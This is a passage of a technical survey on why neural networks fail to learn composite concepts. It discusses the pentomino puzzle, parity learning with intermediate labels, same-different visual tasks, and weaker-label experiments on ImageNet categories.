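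Exceptions and alternatives also complicate dropping part of a rule. Removing an exception makes the rule broader. Without the exception for justification, for example, the number of positive cases rises from 112 to 140, and the result is a weaker property in the required sense, even though the exception is only part of a condition. Removing one of several alternative grounds makes the rule narrower. If breaking an unwritten rule no longer counts as unlawful, the number of positives falls to 56, so the new label is stricter than the original and is not a weaker property. With such rules, it is safer to drop whole conditions, or to check by counting that every original positive is still positive.

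### Later tests on the right to a fair trial

All the cases so far came from a program that already contained the rule. Hunter, a legal scholar, objected in 1999 that such experiments only simulate necessary conditions and are not really about law. Verheij thinks this criticism misses the value of the result but agrees that the networks leave out much of what is typical of legal reasoning, such as landmark precedents and the way decisions change with new circumstances. A known rule helps in diagnosing errors because it supplies the correct answers to every isolating test. However, the generated decisions lack the mistakes and gaps found in real ones.

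In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij moved towards messier data. They used a model, built with the help of legal experts, of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. The model has 32 yes-or-no facts, which combine into five issues, and a violation requires all five issues to be true. The cases were still artificial, because experts would have to annotate real judgments by hand to extract the facts.

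After training on 5,000 cases, the networks reached an average Matthews correlation of 99.49 on ordinary tests, on a scale where 100 is perfect. On the isolating tests, the third issue scored 93.09 and the fifth 94.94, while three others scored between 99.8 and 100. The researchers then trained new networks on non-violation cases in which exactly one issue was false. Scores rose to 98.34 on the third issue, 99.08 on the fifth, and 99.90 on the ordinary tests.

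They attribute the two low scores mainly to the complexity of those issues, the most complicated of the five. The retraining suggests that masking also contributed, because most of the gap closed once no other issue could fail at the same time. The two issues still came last, which masking by other issues can't explain, so their complexity probably matters too.

The advantage of single-failure training was largest for small training sets, which are typical of legal data. It also persisted when the researchers flipped some of the facts at random without changing the verdicts, so that some cases contradicted the rule. Networks trained on single-failure cases stayed ahead on the ordinary test as long as fewer than about 30% of the facts were wrong, and tended to stay ahead on the isolating tests up to about 40%. However, the test cases contained no errors. With real judgments, the isolating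 tests would contain errors too, and a low score could come from a condition that the network had missed or from wrong answers in the test. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025), by the same researchers, Steging, Renooij and Verheij, also uses generated cases, in the form of puzzles about witnesses who accuse one another of lying, partly because language models may already have seen the questions in a published test.

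## Shape puzzles: every part is learned and the whole is not

The networks trained on legal rules scored well while missing a condition or two. A network can also fail in the opposite way, only guessing at a task even though each part is easy to learn on its own. Gülçehre and Bengio (2013), in *Knowledge Matters*, built a picture puzzle on which this happened. They were testing the idea that people master difficult abstractions largely through culture, because other people teach them the intermediate concepts. In the experiment, extra labels for those concepts served as the teacher. The method is closely related to relabelling with weaker properties, but is not an instance of it.

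### Three pentominoes in a picture

Each image has 64 × 64 black or white pixels and contains three pentominoes, shapes made of five squares joined along their edges. The generator divides the image into 64 patches of 8 × 8 pixels and places each shape in a separate patch, rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees and drawn at single or double size. There are ten kinds of shape, and mirror images count as different kinds. The label is "yes" if all three shapes are the same kind, whatever their rotation and size. The generator picks the label at random before it picks the shapes, so guessing gives an error rate of about 50%.

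In the journal version of the paper, Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) report the following test errors, among others, for three sizes of training set.

| Method | 20,000 images | 40,000 images | 80,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 50.2% | 50.2% | 49.6% |
| Decision tree | 48.6% | 49.4% | 49.9% |
| Fully connected network | 49.3% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| Convolutional network | 49.8% | 49.8% | 49.8% |
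| Two-part network, final label only | 48.6% | 36.0% | 12.4% |
| Two-part network, shape labels first | 30.7% | 3.1% | 0.01% |

The methods near 50% failed in different ways. The decision tree misclassified only 6.9% of its 80,000 training images, so it had memorised them without learning a rule that worked on new ones. The convolutional network misclassified half of even its training images.

Gülçehre and Bengio designed the two-part network for the puzzle. The first part is a small network that reads each of the 64 patches separately and has eleven outputs, ten for the kinds of shape and one for an empty patch. The second part takes the resulting 704 numbers and predicts the final label. For the last row of the table, they trained the first part to name the shape in each patch, then trained the second part on the final label. For the row above, they trained both parts together on the final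 label alone.

### Both halves are learnable

The first part learned the shapes perfectly after one pass through 40,000 images. To test the final step separately, Gülçehre and Bengio gave a network with one hidden layer the correct kind of shape for each patch instead of the images. It soon made no errors on the training or test data.

So no single part of the task explains the failure. Masking isn't a good explanation either, because a network with a masked condition scores well, and most of these networks scored at chance.

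The final step needs a fair amount of data, which is probably why the network with shape labels still had a 30.7% error rate after training on 20,000 images. Any two given patches both contain a shape in only one image in 672, so 20,000 images include about 30 examples for each pair of patches, but each pair can hold 100 combinations of shapes.

Shape labels also give the network 64 labels per image instead of one, so the comparison between the last two rows is not quite even. But training with more final labels did not close the gap. A two-part network trained without shape labels still misclassified 27.5% of test images after 1,046,000 newly generated images. Another, which lacked a layer that rescales the first part's outputs to a common mean and spread, still misclassified 50.1% after 1,580,000 images.

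In a further experiment, the researchers trained a two-part network with shape labels for a single pass, then continued with the final label alone. The network misclassified 39% of test images after the first pass but made no errors by the 18th. The same network with the same settings did much worse when trained from random weights with only the final label. The architecture can therefore represent the solution, and the final label is enough to reach it from a good starting point.

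### Parity and uninformative gradients

Parity is the simplest task with this structure. Each input is a string of d random bits, and its label is whether the number of ones at k fixed positions is odd or even. Reading bits and counting ones are both trivial. But if even one of these bits is unknown, odd and even are equally likely, so a network that has found only some of the k bits does no better than one that has found none.

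Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, worked out what this means for training. Neural networks learn by following the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights alter the error fastest. Let p(x) be the network's output for input x, h(x) the correct label, written as +1 or −1, and g(x) the rate at which the output changes as the weights change. For squared error, the average gradient is

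E[p(x)g(x)] − E[h(x)g(x)].

Only the second term depends on which bits matter, and it measures the correlation between h and g. There are 2ᵈ possible parities of d bits, and any two of them are uncorrelated. One fixed function g cannot correlate strongly with many functions that are uncorrelated with one another. Its squared correlations with all 2ᵈ parities add up to at most G², the average squared size of g. Averaged over the parities, the informative term therefore has a squared size of at most

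G²/2ᵈ.

For 30 bits, that is less than a billionth of G². At any setting of the weights, the gradient is nearly the same whichever bits determine the label. The argument holds for any architecture, so a larger network doesn't help.

Experiments by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues agreed with this. They trained networks large enough to represent every parity, with the relevant bits chosen at random. The networks learned less as the strings grew longer, and at around 30 bits they did no better than guessing within a reasonable training time.

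### Training on the parts of a parity

The same researchers then turned parity into a picture task that resembles the pentomino puzzle. Each picture contains one straight line that slopes up or down. An input consists of k pictures, and its label is the parity of their slopes. One small network scores each picture, and a second network combines the scores.

Training on the final label alone worked for one or two pictures and failed completely for three or more. When the researchers added the slope of each line as a second training objective, the network quickly reached a good solution for every number of pictures they tried, with 2,500 training steps instead of 20,000. They also measured the strength of the useful signal in the gradient relative to the random variation between examples. With only the final label, this ratio was so small for three or more pictures that rounding errors could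 hide the signal.

On this basis they dispute Gülçehre and Bengio's 2013 explanation that training gets stuck in "effective local minima". The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Gülçehre and Bengio use the term for any point where training stalls although a better solution exists, and they already note in their 2016 version that true local minima are generally not the reason.

Uninformative gradients can explain why learning starts slowly on the pentomino puzzle, but they give no reason to expect the puzzle to stay unsolved. The kind of any one shape gives no information about the label, just as a single bit gives none about parity. Two shapes give a lot, however, because if they differ the answer must be "no". In this respect the puzzle is closer to the two-picture task, which the networks learned, than to 30-bit parity.

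Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that labels for the parts can make an otherwise intractable parity task learnable. The target is the parity of half of the d input bits, and the learner does not know which half. The extra labels are the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then of pairs of those pairs, and so on up to the answer. The network learns to output these parities in sequence, and each depends on only two earlier symbols.

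With the extra labels, the number of training steps grows polynomially with d. Without them it grows exponentially, at least for training that uses the full gradient. The difference probably comes from how many sets of bits the network has to choose among. With 32 bits, a network that has only the final label must find the right set of 16 bits among about 601 million, whereas each label at the bottom of the tree involves one of only 496 pairs.

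Mistakes could build up along the sequence, since the trained network uses its own earlier results. Wies and colleagues show that the final answer's error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps.

They also trained transformers the size of BERT, a language model from 2018. The networks learned the 32-bit task easily with the tree labels, but without them they had learned nothing after more than two million steps.

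### How intermediate labels differ from weaker properties

The target concept implies a weaker property, as balance implies equal counts. An intermediate label has no such link to the final one. If three pentominoes match, nothing follows about what the twelfth patch contains, and a patch can hold the same shape in a positive image as in a negative one. An intermediate label only has to be useful for computing the answer:

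- Weaker property: if T(x), then P(x).
- Intermediate labels: y(x) = f(z₁(x), …, zₘ(x)), where f can be any function.

The pentomino puzzle does have weaker properties, such as "at least two of the three shapes match", but relabelling by this one might change nothing. The paper says the generator draws the three shapes "without replacement". If this means that all three differ in every negative image, the new labels are identical to the original ones.

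Parity also has weaker properties, but they are hardly useful. For example, if the number of ones among the chosen bits is odd, at least one of those bits is a one. With ten chosen bits, this weaker property holds for 99.9% of all strings, so a network could score 99.9% by always answering "yes".

The function f also affects how a network fails. When f is "and", each component condition correlates with the final label, so a network can learn one condition, improve its score, and go on to the next. Masking may make it stop early, but it will have learned part of the concept. Parity offers no such first step, because no single component correlates with the label. The distance condition of the welfare benefit has the same structure as parity, on a small scale.

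Relabelling tests whether a network can learn a different task, while intermediate supervision keeps the original task and tests whether extra labels make it learnable.

### Too little signal or too few layers

Networks may learn every part but not the whole because the final label carries too little signal, or because the network cannot perform all the steps in one pass. Recent work on chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate results before it answers, helps distinguish these causes.

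He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on parity in three ways. The first group wrote out the running parity after each bit and was always right at lengths from 8 to 256 bits. The second group wrote nothing out but was trained to predict the running parity at each position. Of its 18 networks, 15 reached at least 99.7% accuracy and the other three stayed at 50%. The third group was trained to predict only the final answer, and reached 66% accuracy on 8 bits and 50% on longer inputs.

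The second group shows that the architecture can compute parity without writing down the steps, so the third group lacked training signal, not capacity. Running targets may help partly because the first few involve only a few bits and are therefore easy to learn. In the same set-up, networks trained only on final answers also failed to add eight numbers modulo 60, while networks with running targets learned to do it.

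The outcome was different on a task where a network has to combine a sequence of moves, drawn from a set of 60, and the order matters. Networks that wrote out each intermediate result were always right, up to 128 moves. Networks that were trained to predict the running result but wrote nothing out failed once the sequence became too long for their depth. Two-layer networks failed at 16 moves and four-layer networks at 64, while eight-layer networks still scored 88.6% at 64. The labels were as detailed as they could be, but the networks that failed had too few layers to apply the steps one after another.

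This suggests a follow-up test for a network that learns every part but not the whole. One can add the intermediate labels as training targets without changing the architecture or the final task. If the network then learns the whole, it probably had too little training signal before. If it still fails, and fails sooner on longer inputs, it is probably not deep enough.

Two more papers prove that a network can train on intermediate steps and then answer without them. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), a simplified one-layer transformer learns the parity of an unknown set of bits from step-by-step labels, then gives the answer directly. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) removes the steps in log₂k stages for a parity of k bits.

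Intermediate labels can also reduce the number of examples needed. According to *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), if a single step is learnable from a limited number of examples, the number needed does not depend on the number of steps when every step is labelled, but can grow in proportion to it when only the final answers are given. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) also cites a proof that learning from final answers can be computationally intractable even when learning the single step is easy.

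The whole can also be easier to learn than its parts. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs tasks in which a single step takes many examples to learn, but the result of two consecutive steps takes none. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a parity task on which the gradient provides no information when layers are trained one at a time, but training all layers together works. A network that fails on an intermediate label may therefore still learn the whole task, so the failure does not prove that this part is the obstacle.

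### Other networks, starting points and data

The pentomino result may only mean that Gülçehre and Bengio used the wrong network or training method. Their own figures give this objection some support. The two-part network improved steadily with more data even without shape labels, and a larger version reached a test error of 6.7% on 80,000 images.

Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, showed that a network can learn this puzzle from the final label alone. Their small, fully connected network reached 100% accuracy when trained on 486,000 images, and its error was 1% with the original set of 80,000. They changed the optimiser, the activation function and the distribution of the starting weights, and added batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network during training. None of these changes gave the network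 information about shapes. Their reconstruction of the original network also made progress, but only after more than 1,000 passes through the data.

So the 2013 failure was specific to particular networks and training methods. But the same pattern soon reappeared on a harder puzzle. In Ramapuram and Webb's All-Pairs task, a network sees an even number of symbols and must decide whether they can all be divided into matching pairs. With eight symbols of four kinds, ResNet-34, a standard image-recognition network, averaged 79% after 100 million training images, and the much larger VGG-19 scored 51%. Yet a simple convolutional network learned to tell the symbols apart perfectly, and a fully connected network easily solved the puzzle when given the count of each kind.

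The researchers then designed a network that counts how often each type of local pattern occurs in the image. It reached 100% accuracy with less than a twentieth of ResNet-34's parameters. They needed no intermediate labels, but they got the idea for the design by studying the task.

All-Pairs is a conjunction of parities, because the symbols pair off exactly when the number of each kind is even. The leave-one-out label is no use here, because dropping one condition changes no labels. The total number of symbols is even, so the number of kinds with an odd count is also even, and every negative image therefore breaks at least two conditions. The one-property label still works, and a relabelling run could test whether a network can learn to tell if the number of circles is even.

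For parity itself, the evidence on starting weights is mixed. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the 2017 theorem does not prove gradient training must fail, and that carefully designed starting weights might make it succeed. *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?* (2018) started networks from a hand-built solution with random noise added. The networks recovered the solution when the noise was small but not when it was large.

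*Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) found that how the starting weights are randomly chosen can affect whether a network learns a parity. When nearly all the bits count towards the parity, a two-layer network can learn it perfectly if each starting weight is randomly set to one of two opposite values. If the weights are drawn from a bell curve instead, the network provably cannot do this under limited numerical precision. Earlier work cited in the paper shows that when many bits count and many do not, training with large batches and limited precision fails whatever the starting weights.

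Changing the kind of data is more promising than adding more of the same. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) reviews several studies in which networks learned parity once the bits were no longer equally likely to be zero or one. To see why this can work, suppose that ten bits matter and each bit is a one only 5% of the time. The label is then "odd" in 69% of the strings where a given relevant bit is a one, and in 31% of those where it is a zero. An irrelevant bit makes no difference. Each relevant bit therefore correlates with the label by itself, so the network can find them one at a time, without intermediate labels.

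## The same images under two rules: sameness and position

Solving the pentomino puzzle requires judging whether shapes match, and most of the networks failed. They may have had trouble reading the pictures or learning the rule. In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) separated these explanations by labelling the same pictures in two ways, by whether two items match and by how they are arranged. They tested convolutional networks, which pass small learned filters across an image. *Not-So-CLEVR* (Kim, Ricci and Serre, 2018) describes the work at greater length and adds experiments.

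As in a relabelling run, the inputs stay fixed and only the labels change. However, neither rule is a weaker version of the other, so the experiment is closely similar to the relabelling procedure but not an example of it.

### Twenty-three visual puzzles

The work began with the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 yes-or-no problems that Fleuret and colleagues published in 2011. The images show closed black curves on a white background. In problem 1, the answer is "yes" if two shapes are identical apart from their position. In problem 9, it is "yes" if the largest of three shapes lies between the other two.

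Kim and colleagues trained nine networks on each problem, combining two, four or six convolutional layers with three filter sizes. Each problem had a million training images and a million test images. They then sorted the problems by their published descriptions. Problems described with words like "same" or "identical" counted as same-different problems, those described with phrases like "left of" or "touching" counted as spatial problems, and one problem belonged to both categories.

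Even the best network for each problem did worse on the same-different problems than on the spatial ones. The networks learned many of the spatial problems well but stayed close to chance on some of the same-different problems. The hardest was problem 20, in which one shape must be the mirror image of the other, though people in the 2011 study needed only about six examples to learn it. Network size also mattered more for the same-different problems, on which deeper networks did clearly better. On the spatial problems, the best and worst networks differed by less than 10%. *Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components in Sameness versus Spatial-Relation Visual Reasoning* independently confirmed that spatial relations are much easier for convolutional networks.

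The problems differ in their images as well as their rules, so this split doesn't prove that sameness causes the difficulty. Problem 1 has two shapes, problem 9 has three, and another problem always pairs a large shape with a small one. Any of these differences could make a problem easier or harder, whatever its rule.

### One set of images, two labels

The researchers therefore built a new test, the parametric SVRT or PSVRT, in which every image can carry either label. In the basic version with two items, the generator works as follows:

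1. It picks one of four combinations with equal probability: same and horizontal, same and vertical, different and horizontal, or different and vertical.
2. It fills a small square with random black and white pixels. For a "same" image it copies this pattern, and for a "different" image it draws another one.
3. It places both squares on a blank background, at least one pixel apart, in random positions that fit the chosen arrangement.

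An image is horizontal or vertical depending on whether the line between the two centres is closer to one direction or the other.

This design avoids several problems that complicated earlier cases. Under each rule, half the images are positive, so the base rates match. Sameness and position are also statistically independent, so neither can be a shortcut for the other. Steging, Renooij and Verheij changed the features and the cases along with the rule when they simplified their welfare benefit, but here only the labels change. If a network learns position but not sameness, the failure can't be due to the number of images, their encoding or a training method that fails on everything.

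The comparison can't show which part of sameness is difficult. A matching pair may be horizontal or vertical, so position is not one of the conditions that make up sameness. An equal number of white pixels in both patterns would be a truly weaker property, since it holds for every matching pair and also for about 14% of different pairs of 4 × 4 patterns. A network that had learned only to compare these counts would score about 93% on sameness. Relabelling the images by whether the counts match could test whether the architecture can learn to compare them.

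The two rules also require different amounts of detail. Position is still visible in a blurred image, whereas sameness depends on individual pixels. Kim and colleagues considered whether their networks lost too much detail in the intermediate layers, but doubted it for two reasons. The networks did best on the smallest images, where the items are closest together and blurring should hurt most. A network with the same convolutional layers also learned sameness easily once it received the two items separately.

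### How much training each rule needed

For the main experiment, the researchers chose a network with four convolutional layers that could learn both rules when the image was 60 pixels wide and contained two items, each 4 pixels wide. They then varied one factor at a time and trained the network from scratch for each setting, with ten random starts and 20 million images per run. They placed smaller images on a blank 180 × 180 background, so the input size never changed.

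| What varied | Range | Position | Sameness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item width | 3 to 7 pixels | learned in every run | little change |
| Image width | 30 to 180 pixels | learned in every run | accuracy fell, and above 60 pixels more than half the runs stayed at chance |
| Number of items | 2 to 6 | learned in every run | accuracy fell |

The networks began to learn position immediately and soon approached 100% accuracy. They stayed at chance on sameness for a while and then, if they learned it at all, improved abruptly. To combine speed and final accuracy in one number, the researchers averaged accuracy over the whole run. Among the runs that learned sameness, this average fell from about 95% to 80% as image size or the number of items increased.

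Two larger networks showed the same pattern. One had twice as many filters and four times as many units in its final layers, and the other had twice as many convolutional layers. Both reached higher accuracy when they learned, but they more often failed to learn at all.

There was no separate test set, but the generator made new images throughout training, so accuracy on them is close to accuracy on unseen images of the same kind. A run counted as having learned once its accuracy passed 55%, which is a low bar. Two identical patterns have the same surplus of black or white pixels, so the total brightness of a "same" image tends to be more extreme. By calculation, a network that only added up the pixels could reach about 62% with two 4 × 4 items. The successful runs had averages of 80% and above, so they typically did much better than this.

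### Why larger images were harder

Kim and colleagues suggest that the networks learned "subtraction templates", filters that subtract one region of the image from another. If the regions contain the same pattern, the result is zero. Such a filter works for any pattern, but only for items a certain distance apart in a certain direction, so the network needs a different filter for each relative position.

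Counting the possibilities supports this idea. Two items 4 pixels wide can take about 1,400 relative positions in an image 30 pixels wide, 6,300 at 60 pixels and 62,000 at 180. Widening the items from 3 to 7 pixels raises the number of possible patterns far more, from 512 to over 500 trillion, yet it hardly affected learning. The networks struggled with the number of places to compare rather than the number of patterns.

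The evidence is indirect, though, and one result fits less well. An image with several items counts as "same" if any two match, so one template should often be enough. The researchers expected extra items to cause little trouble, but accuracy fell when they added them.

To test whether finding the items was the obstacle, they put each item in a separate image, at its original position. Two identical copies of the convolutional network processed these images, and a final classifier compared the results. This setup, called a Siamese network, learned either rule within 5 million images at every image size. The network could easily compare the items once it no longer had to find them in one image, much as the pentomino puzzle had become solvable with ready-made shape labels.

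A relation network, which compares every pair of locations in the image, had no such advantage. Its performance declined as the images got larger, as the ordinary networks' did, and it never learned sameness at 180 pixels. Another test used two shapes in six colours, and the researchers withheld one of the twelve combinations, such as a cyan square, from training. The relation network reached about 90% accuracy on its training images but scored at chance on images with the withheld combination.

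### A deeper network solves the puzzles

Kim and colleagues concluded that feedforward networks, in which information passes once from input to output, have a "fundamental inability" to learn visual relations efficiently and robustly. They proposed that learning these relations may require feedback mechanisms such as attention and working memory.

In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50 on the SVRT. This 50-layer feedforward network had already learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. It reached high accuracy on all 23 problems with only 28,000 training images per problem, compared with a million in 2018. With 1,000 images per problem, it still did worse on same-different problems than on spatial ones.

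So feedback is not necessary for these problems. Funke and colleagues add that the difference in difficulty between the two rules may not be unique to networks. People who learn a puzzle from six examples already have a lifetime of visual experience, and sameness might also be harder for a human visual system without that experience.

Their experiment changed depth and prior training together, so it can't show which mattered. Other work suggests that depth matters. According to *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning*, ResNets exceed 99% on problem 1, while the shallower AlexNet stays at chance. ResNets also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, but *Solving the same-different task with convolutional neural networks* (2021) found they make only a marginal difference.

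### Passing one family of images and failing another

A high score on new SVRT images does not show what the network has learned, because the same program generates the training and test images. In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, Puebla and Bowers (2022) created nine new families of images for problem 1. These follow the same rule but draw the shapes differently, for example as regular polygons, filled shapes, coloured outlines or arrows.

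They trained ten copies of each network on 28,000 original images and tested them on 5,600 images from each family. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen "same" image a higher score than a randomly chosen "different" one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. They treated 0.7 or less as poor.

ResNet-50 scored above 0.9 on the original images and above 0.8 on the three families that most resemble them. It did poorly on coloured outlines, filled shapes, arrows and "lines", a family in which each item is a bent line. ResNets with 18 to 152 layers showed the same overall pattern.

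The networks might have failed only because they had never seen arrows or filled shapes, so Puebla and Bowers trained them on all the original and new families except one and tested them on the one left out. Performance improved overall, but every network still did poorly on lines, and scores on arrows were borderline at best.

In another experiment they gave the same images two labels, as Kim and colleagues had done. They trained the networks to judge whether the lower item was to the left or right of the upper one using images from every family, but to judge sameness using only the original images. The networks judged position almost perfectly in all ten families. The two ResNets still did poorly on the sameness of lines and arrows, and a relation network did poorly on arrows. The position results show that the networks could process the unfamiliar images well enough to locate the items.

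The pattern persisted after training on both tasks with all ten families and testing on four new ones. Accuracy on the position task was again at ceiling. Accuracy on the sameness task was acceptable for rectangles but poor for straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. The typical mistake was to call different items the same.

The way the "different" images were made may partly explain the errors, though the paper does not discuss this. Two random curves from the original problem differ in almost every respect. In "different" images from the lines, arrows and scrambled families, the two items have the same parts in a different arrangement. These images are single-failure examples for the condition that the parts be arranged alike, and the original training images contain hardly any such examples. The condition could therefore be masked, and a network that had missed it would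 answer "same" too often, as was observed.

Masking can't explain all the failures, however. When the researchers left lines out of the training images but kept arrows and scrambled shapes, the networks still failed on lines. The networks may have learned a separate version of the condition for each family.

Siamese networks, which separate the items, did not fully solve the problem either. Those trained on the irregular polygons also did poorly on lines and scrambled shapes. Puebla and Bowers concluded that learning the relation is "beyond the scope of current DCNNs" (deep convolutional networks).

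### The same networks with a different training method

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) tried a different way of training the small networks from 2018. Their tasks were the original SVRT problem and Puebla and Bowers's nine new families. With standard training on all ten, networks with two, four and six convolutional layers averaged almost exactly 50%, even on new images from families they had trained on. There were a few exceptions, such as a two-layer network that reached 99% on scrambled shapes.

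The alternative was meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly across many related tasks. The training data consist of small episodes, each from a single family. An episode has four to ten labelled practice images and three further images as a test. Starting from weights θ, a copy of the network takes a small training step on the practice images:

φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ).

Here Lₜ is the error on family t, ∇Lₜ is its gradient and α sets the size of the step. The method then adjusts θ so that the adapted weights φₜ produce fewer errors on the test images. Features that help only with the practice images don't reduce these errors, which encourages the network to learn features that also work on the test images.

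With 1,000 episodes per family, the six-layer network became almost perfect on all ten families, while the two-layer network stayed at chance on most. The standard networks had trained on the same images, so neither the data nor the architecture can explain their failure. However, the standard networks used a learning rate of 0.001, while the main loop of meta-learning used 0.0001. A standard run at the lower rate would have made the comparison cleaner.

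Gupta and colleagues then left one family at a time out of training. The six-layer network scored about 95% or more on most of the omitted families. It did worse on arrows, lines and scrambled shapes, the three in which only the arrangement of the parts differs, though it stayed above chance even on lines.

This test is probably not equivalent to the one in Puebla and Bowers, so its result may not directly answer theirs. If the test episodes had the same form as the training episodes, the network received a few labelled images from the new family and adapted to them before it answered. The 2022 networks received no sameness labels for the family they were tested on. The 2025 result shows that a small convolutional network can learn sameness in a form that transfers with a little further training, but not how well it would transfer without that training.

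### Other training settings and newer models

Even ordinary training can succeed with different settings. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) trained simple fully connected networks on a version of PSVRT and tested them on new patterns. The researchers varied how much the networks' internal features changed during training. Networks whose features changed a lot needed fewer training patterns and had perfect accuracy at every image size tested, while those whose features barely changed became less accurate as image size increased.

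Their images are easier in one important way, because the patterns sit on a fixed grid. An image three cells wide has only 36 pairs of positions, compared with thousands of relative positions in the 2018 images. The result therefore doesn't show that the same setting would have worked for the 2018 networks. More change was also not always better, since the setting with the most change gave the worst results when the task was to decide whether two photographs belonged to the same category.

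Gupta and colleagues cite *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) as evidence that larger models, specifically vision transformers with extensive prior training, can learn a version of sameness that generalises.

Spatial relations can be hard for models. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) tested vision-language models on a benchmark with 66 spatial relations. A GPT model was right on 66 of 100 items, and on 77 when the researchers added a verification step. A Qwen model improved from 78.5% to 84.0% on 400 items with procedures tailored to particular relations, but a generic verification step did not help it. Position scores on PSVRT are near-perfect probably largely because its images contain only small squares.

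### From "not learned" to "not learnable"

The 2018 and 2022 experiments suggested a stronger conclusion than they could support. Puebla told Nautilus that "it's very unlikely that CNNs are going to solve this problem" by themselves. Funke agreed that the networks in the 2022 study had not generalised the concept, but urged great caution in claiming that convolutional networks in general cannot learn it.

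A failed run shows that one architecture did not learn the property from particular data with a particular training method. Calling the property unlearnable for that architecture is a claim about every reasonable choice of data and method. One successful run would refute that claim, but establishing it would require a proof that covers all those choices, because failed runs always leave some untried.

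It also helps to ask whether the architecture can represent the property at all. Tong and Pehlevan answer this for a simple case by writing down the weights of a network with four hidden units. For two lists of numbers x and y, it computes

f(x, y) = |Σ(xᵢ + yᵢ)| − ρ|Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)|

and answers "same" if the result is positive. When the lists are identical, the second term is zero. When they are independent draws from a bell curve, the answer is "different" with probability (2/π)arctan ρ, which is 93.7% for ρ = 10 and 99.4% for ρ = 100. For black and white patterns, this particular network would only compare totals, so it would fail on the 14% of different pairs with equal counts. If weights that solve a task exist but training doesn't find them, the fault lies in the training or the data.

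Before blaming the property, one should therefore vary at least the following.

| What to vary | What happened on same-different tasks |
|---|---|
| Random starting weights | With the same settings, some of Kim and colleagues' runs learned sameness and others stayed at chance |
| Depth and prior training | Networks of up to six layers failed several SVRT problems, but a pretrained ResNet-50 learned all 23 |
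| Variety of the training images | More families improved Puebla and Bowers's results overall, but not enough for lines |
| Training method and settings | Meta-learning took a six-layer network from chance to almost perfect on the same images |
| Form of the input | Giving the network each item separately removed nearly all the effect of image size |

Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2020) warn in *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* that, even when a network succeeds, flaws in the data set can make it unclear whether it has learned a relation. In CLEVR, a well-known set of rendered scenes on which relation networks exceeded human performance, objects come in only 96 combinations of shape, size, material and colour. That is less than seven bits of information per object, compared with 16 bits for a 4 × 4 PSVRT pattern, and a network may be able to memorise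 much of this information.

Later results support the comparison between the two rules better than they support the claim about what networks can't learn. Funke and colleagues' ResNet-50 learned every SVRT problem, but it still did worse on sameness when trained on only 1,000 images. Puebla and Bowers's networks classified position almost perfectly in images whose sameness they misclassified. On these simple images, learning sameness took more data or a better training method than learning position did.

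## Broader categories and looser rules: whether a weaker label is easier to learn

Networks learned position more easily than sameness, but neither rule implies the other. When one label is a weaker version of another, it draws fewer distinctions but may not be easier to learn. If it is easier, a network that fails on it must have a very basic gap.

A weaker label is not necessarily easier to learn. For example, a network can learn to recognise a string of 30 zeros by adding up the bits. That string also has an even number of ones, namely none, at any chosen set of positions, so even parity at those positions is a weaker property. Yet networks trained by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did no better than guessing on parities for strings of about this length. Only experiments can therefore show whether weaker labels are usually easier, and the relevant ones concern image categories, visual attributes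 and the behaviour of programs.

### Scoring one network on broad and narrow categories

WordNet is a database that arranges nouns from general to specific, so "dog" is above "bulldog". The more general word is called a hypernym. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet come from WordNet, so each class also belongs to several broader categories. Every tabby cat is an animal, which makes "animal" a weaker property than "tabby cat".

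Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, trained networks on the 1,000 classes and then, without retraining, scored their predictions at broader levels. If a network mistakes a tabby cat for another kind of cat, it gets the class wrong, but its prediction still counts as correct at the level of "animal". At the broadest level they used three groups: 522 classes of artefacts, 398 of animals and 80 of everything else. As a control label, they also divided the classes at random into three groups of the same sizes.

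| Network | 1,000 classes | Three WordNet groups | Three random groups | Random groups, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.0% | 97.7% | 87.6% | 88.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 96.3% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.6% | 97.1% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| MobileNet-V3 | 75.6% | 97.2% | 86.3% | 86.3% |

The predicted scores in the last column come from a formula in the paper. If a network names the right class with probability a, and group r contains a share pᵣ of the images, its expected accuracy on random groups is

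a + (1 − a)Σpᵣ².

The second term covers wrong answers that fall in the right group by chance. With these three sizes, that happens to about 44% of wrong answers.

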